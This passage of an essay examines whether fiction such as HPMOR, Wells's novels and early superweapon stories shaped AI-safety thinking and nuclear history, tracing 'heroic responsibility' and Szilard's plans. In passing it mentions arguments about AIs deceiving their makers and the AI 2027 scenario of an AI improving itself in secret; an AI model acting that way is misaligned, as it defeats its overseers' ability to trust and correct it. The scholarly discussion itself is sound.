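Some writers explicitly link these visions to fiction. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, starts from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's work among the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, whose myths established who owned the land by recounting where each group's ancestors had come out of the ground. She thinks that founders' stories about visionary disruptors give them authority in a similar way, and that mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English probably shaped Silicon Valley's stories more than anything else.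 She doesn't test this interpretation. Grba (2026), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, also counts science fiction among the forces behind speculation about AI, but lists it alongside religiosity, poor scholarship and business interests, so science fiction's own share is hard to judge.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes novels from "sociotechnical fictions", which the others tend to treat as the same thing. Sociotechnical fictions are scenarios, prototypes and metaphors that describe technologies that don't exist yet. They come from engineers and investors, so people seldom recognise them as invented. A forecast of AGI with a date and a graph could be one. The distinction matters because a laboratory's business plan can rely heavily on imagination without drawing on any novels.

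### Replies from the community

One early reader from the community complained that the abstract of Ahmed and her colleagues' study was hard to follow and didn't state the main finding. The complaint is partly fair, because showing that a community shares jargon, money and friends, as physicists also do, doesn't show that it is wrong.

Some people in the field agree that it is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions outside the universities avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Peer review is slow, but it makes authors persuade strangers who haven't read the same blogs.

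A few members go further than the sociologists. In *noosphere89's shortform*, noosphere89 called rationalist fiction "basically the foundation of a lot of AI doom content" and blamed it for weak arguments about AIs that deceive their makers. Supporting such a claim would require finding an assumption that appeared in a story before it appeared in an argument. Some of the central assumptions appeared in arguments first. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a teacher and science fiction writer, popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, and Yudkowsky didn't start HPMOR until 2010.

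Other members are proud of the novel's influence. In *When can Fiction Change the World?*, Underwood called it a clear example of a book that had an important impact, provided that the people it recruited are doing good. Underwood, who makes a living writing sequels to and variations on Jane Austen's novels, decided to spend part of his working time on novels that might improve the debate about AI. If other writers do the same and state their intentions, future scholars will find their influence easier to study.

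*AI 2027* has provoked the sharpest exchange. In the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the linguist Emily Bender described it as "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" that poses as science or policy advice. Fan fiction relies on readers who already know the characters, and *AI 2027* is easier to accept for readers who already expect an AI to improve itself in secret. But unlike fan fiction, it has supporting forecasts whose assumptions a sceptical reader can check. It is also labelled a scenario. Politicians may well have read it less carefully, and Bender's complaint is strongest against readers who accepted the plot without reading the forecasts.

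### "Heroic responsibility", 2011 to 2017

The phrase "heroic responsibility", the idea that you are to blame for whatever happens even if it was somebody else's job, is a good one to trace because its first appearance is known and LessWrong dates its posts. If a story can influence a community's plans, we should be able to trace the phrase from the novel to LessWrong, and from there to arguments about who should control AI.

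In 2011, Yudkowsky published the chapter in which Harry explains the idea to Hermione. In October 2014, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse who posted as Swimmer963, wrote a LessWrong essay on what the idea would mean in a hospital, where patients depend on people who do their own jobs and trust others to do theirs. She followed it in January 2015 with "The Importance of Sidekicks". She wanted to help with someone else's mission rather than lead her own, and she suspected that the community's enthusiasm for heroes was driving away people like her.

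These posts fit Fine's account. By then, members could use the phrase without retelling the plot, and they used it to discuss their own careers. They also argued about it, so using the same reference did not mean that they agreed. The second post suggests that the phrase could have affected the community's beliefs without persuading anybody, because people who disliked hero talk might leave.

In 2017 Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when an individual can expect to do better than established institutions. In a companion dialogue, "Hero Licensing", a sceptic tells him that he lacks the standing to attempt something as ambitious as HPMOR. By then he was using the language of heroes in a general argument about individuals and institutions, which is close to the question of whether a small team should act when governments won't.

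The evidence linking the novel to AI strategy is weak. The argument for a pivotal act resembles heroic responsibility, because it holds that staying harmless does not excuse a careful team if somebody else destroys the world. But Yudkowsky does not use heroic responsibility as a premise in *AGI Ruin*. He also did not need the novel to adopt the attitude, since he had helped found MIRI ten years before he started writing it. The phrase probably named something he had long believed.

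The order could be different for other people, since many of them met the phrase "heroic responsibility" before the argument. The best evidence would be a dated post whose author argues that one laboratory should act alone and gives heroic responsibility as the reason, particularly if the author had earlier taken the opposite view. Researchers could look for such posts in the forum's archive. They could also check whether people who used the phrase approvingly before 2015 were more favourable to pivotal acts in 2022 than people who joined at the same time and never used it.

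### Leo Szilard and H. G. Wells

The physicist Leo Szilard's case is much better documented. He said he read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) in 1932. In the novel, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and a war in the 1950s destroys the great cities with what Wells called atomic bombs. The surviving leaders then meet in a Swiss village and agree to set up a world government (a singleton, in Bostrom's terms), which takes control of all the material that could make more bombs. A king tries to bomb the meeting and rule the world himself, which would also create a singleton, but he is killed.

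In September 1933 Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Annoyed, he looked for a way to do it and thought of the chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more. In March 1934 he sent pages of Wells's novel to Hugo Hirst, a British industrialist, and wrote that the novelist's forecast might prove better than the scientists'. He also patented his idea and assigned the patent to the British navy in 1936 to keep it secret. He later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

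Historians generally accept this sequence but are less sure how much the novel contributed to the physics. Szilard said that it greatly impressed him, but that he regarded it as only fiction and it didn't start him thinking about whether such things could happen. He could hardly have thought of a chain reaction before 1932, when James Chadwick discovered the neutron, the particle that makes one possible. After German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, several groups of physicists thought of a chain reaction within weeks, without drawing on Wells's novel.

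The novel seems to have mattered more for what Szilard did with the idea. Most physicists published whatever they found, but in early 1939 Szilard urged colleagues in America and France to keep their uranium results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published. By then fear of Hitler was reason enough for secrecy, but Szilard had wanted it since 1934, when almost nobody else thought there was anything to hide. That early date is the best evidence that Wells influenced him.

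Szilard also had a plan for a ruling elite, which he called the *Bund*, German for a league or order. He wanted to select the most gifted young people while they were still at school, teach them to think independently and bring them together in a close community. In time the order might advise the government, work alongside parliament or even replace it. The plan, which survives in a document he wrote around 1930, closely resembles what critics say AI researchers learned from novels.

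Wells is an obvious source here too, but Szilard recalled having the idea of the Bund in the mid-1920s, before Wells published *The Open Conspiracy* (1928). That book called on scientifically minded people to work towards a world republic. Szilard admired it, went to London in 1929 to meet Wells, and used Wells's phrase for years afterwards. He might have got the idea of the Bund from an earlier Wells book, *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which a self-disciplined order called the samurai runs the world. He might equally have got it from Germany, which was full of youth leagues called *Bünde*, or from his low opinion of the German parliament. Szilard named *The Tragedy of Man*, a Hungarian verse drama he had read at ten, as the book that had influenced him most.

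Historians can argue about all this in such detail because Szilard kept nearly everything, including letters from the time, dated patents, drafts of the Bund and recorded interviews in which he looked back on his life. Questions that a letter can answer are nearly settled, but the argument is still open where his memory is the only source, as it is for the Bund's beginnings. No comparable document from before 2010 connects Hassabis's plan for a single project with *Ender's Game*.

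Szilard never founded his order. He tried to influence governments in ordinary ways: he helped persuade Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, organised a petition in 1945 against using it on Japan without warning, and later raised money for politicians who favoured arms control. He returned to the idea in a story of his own, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), in which an institute of scientists steers the world towards disarmament and gives the credit to highly intelligent dolphins.

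### H. Bruce Franklin and the superweapon

In *War Stars* (1988), the literary historian H. Bruce Franklin argued that Americans had dreamed for more than a century of a weapon so terrible that it would end war, and that their leaders acted on this dream when they built and used the atomic bomb. He traced the dream to Robert Fulton, who thought around 1800 that his submarines and torpedoes would make navies useless and bring peace to the seas.

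Franklin's best material is the popular fiction published between about 1880 and the First World War. In Frank Stockton's *The Great War Syndicate* (1889), a group of rich businessmen contracts with the American government to run its war with Britain. They demonstrate an irresistible new bomb, Britain gives in, and the two countries use their monopoly on the weapon to keep the peace. This is close to a decisive strategic advantage in private hands, more than a century before Hassabis co-founded DeepMind. In *The Man Who Rocked the Earth*, by Arthur Train and the physicist Robert Williams Wood, serialised from 1914, a mysterious inventor with an atomic weapon forces the warring nations to stop. In Jack London's "The Unparalleled Invasion" (1910), the darkest of the three, Western countries exterminate the Chinese with germs dropped from aircraft, and an age of peace and progress follows.

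London's story appeared in *McClure's*, a magazine that the young Harry Truman read eagerly. Truman also carried in his wallet, for most of his life, lines he had copied from Tennyson's "Locksley Hall". The poem describes a future of battles between fleets of aircraft, followed by a "Parliament of man" and a world federation. Franklin therefore had evidence that Truman, who ordered the bombing of Hiroshima, had encountered this kind of writing when young and treasured some of it.

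Few scholars would deny that such stories were common, or that many Americans hoped the bomb would abolish war, but it is much harder to show that the stories influenced the decision to use it in 1945. Roosevelt approved the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Truman received his first full briefing on it in April 1945, when it was nearly finished. Historians who study why Truman used the bomb mostly disagree about other motives: ending the war quickly, avoiding an invasion of Japan, impressing the Soviet Union, or simply not stopping a project that had cost two billion dollars. They base their arguments on minutes, cables and diaries, and rarely mention stories from old magazines.

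Franklin could reply that nobody writes down an assumption that everyone shares, so the minutes would look the same whether or not he is right. That may be true, but then the minutes can't support him. His evidence shows what millions of people could read and, in Truman's case, what one of them did read, but not what Truman was thinking when he made his decision. In his diary in July 1945, Truman compared the new weapon to the fire and destruction prophesied in the Bible. The paper in his wallet is the closest thing to a link between his reading and his hopes for peace, but Tennyson's peace comes from a world parliament, not from an American monopoly on the bomb.
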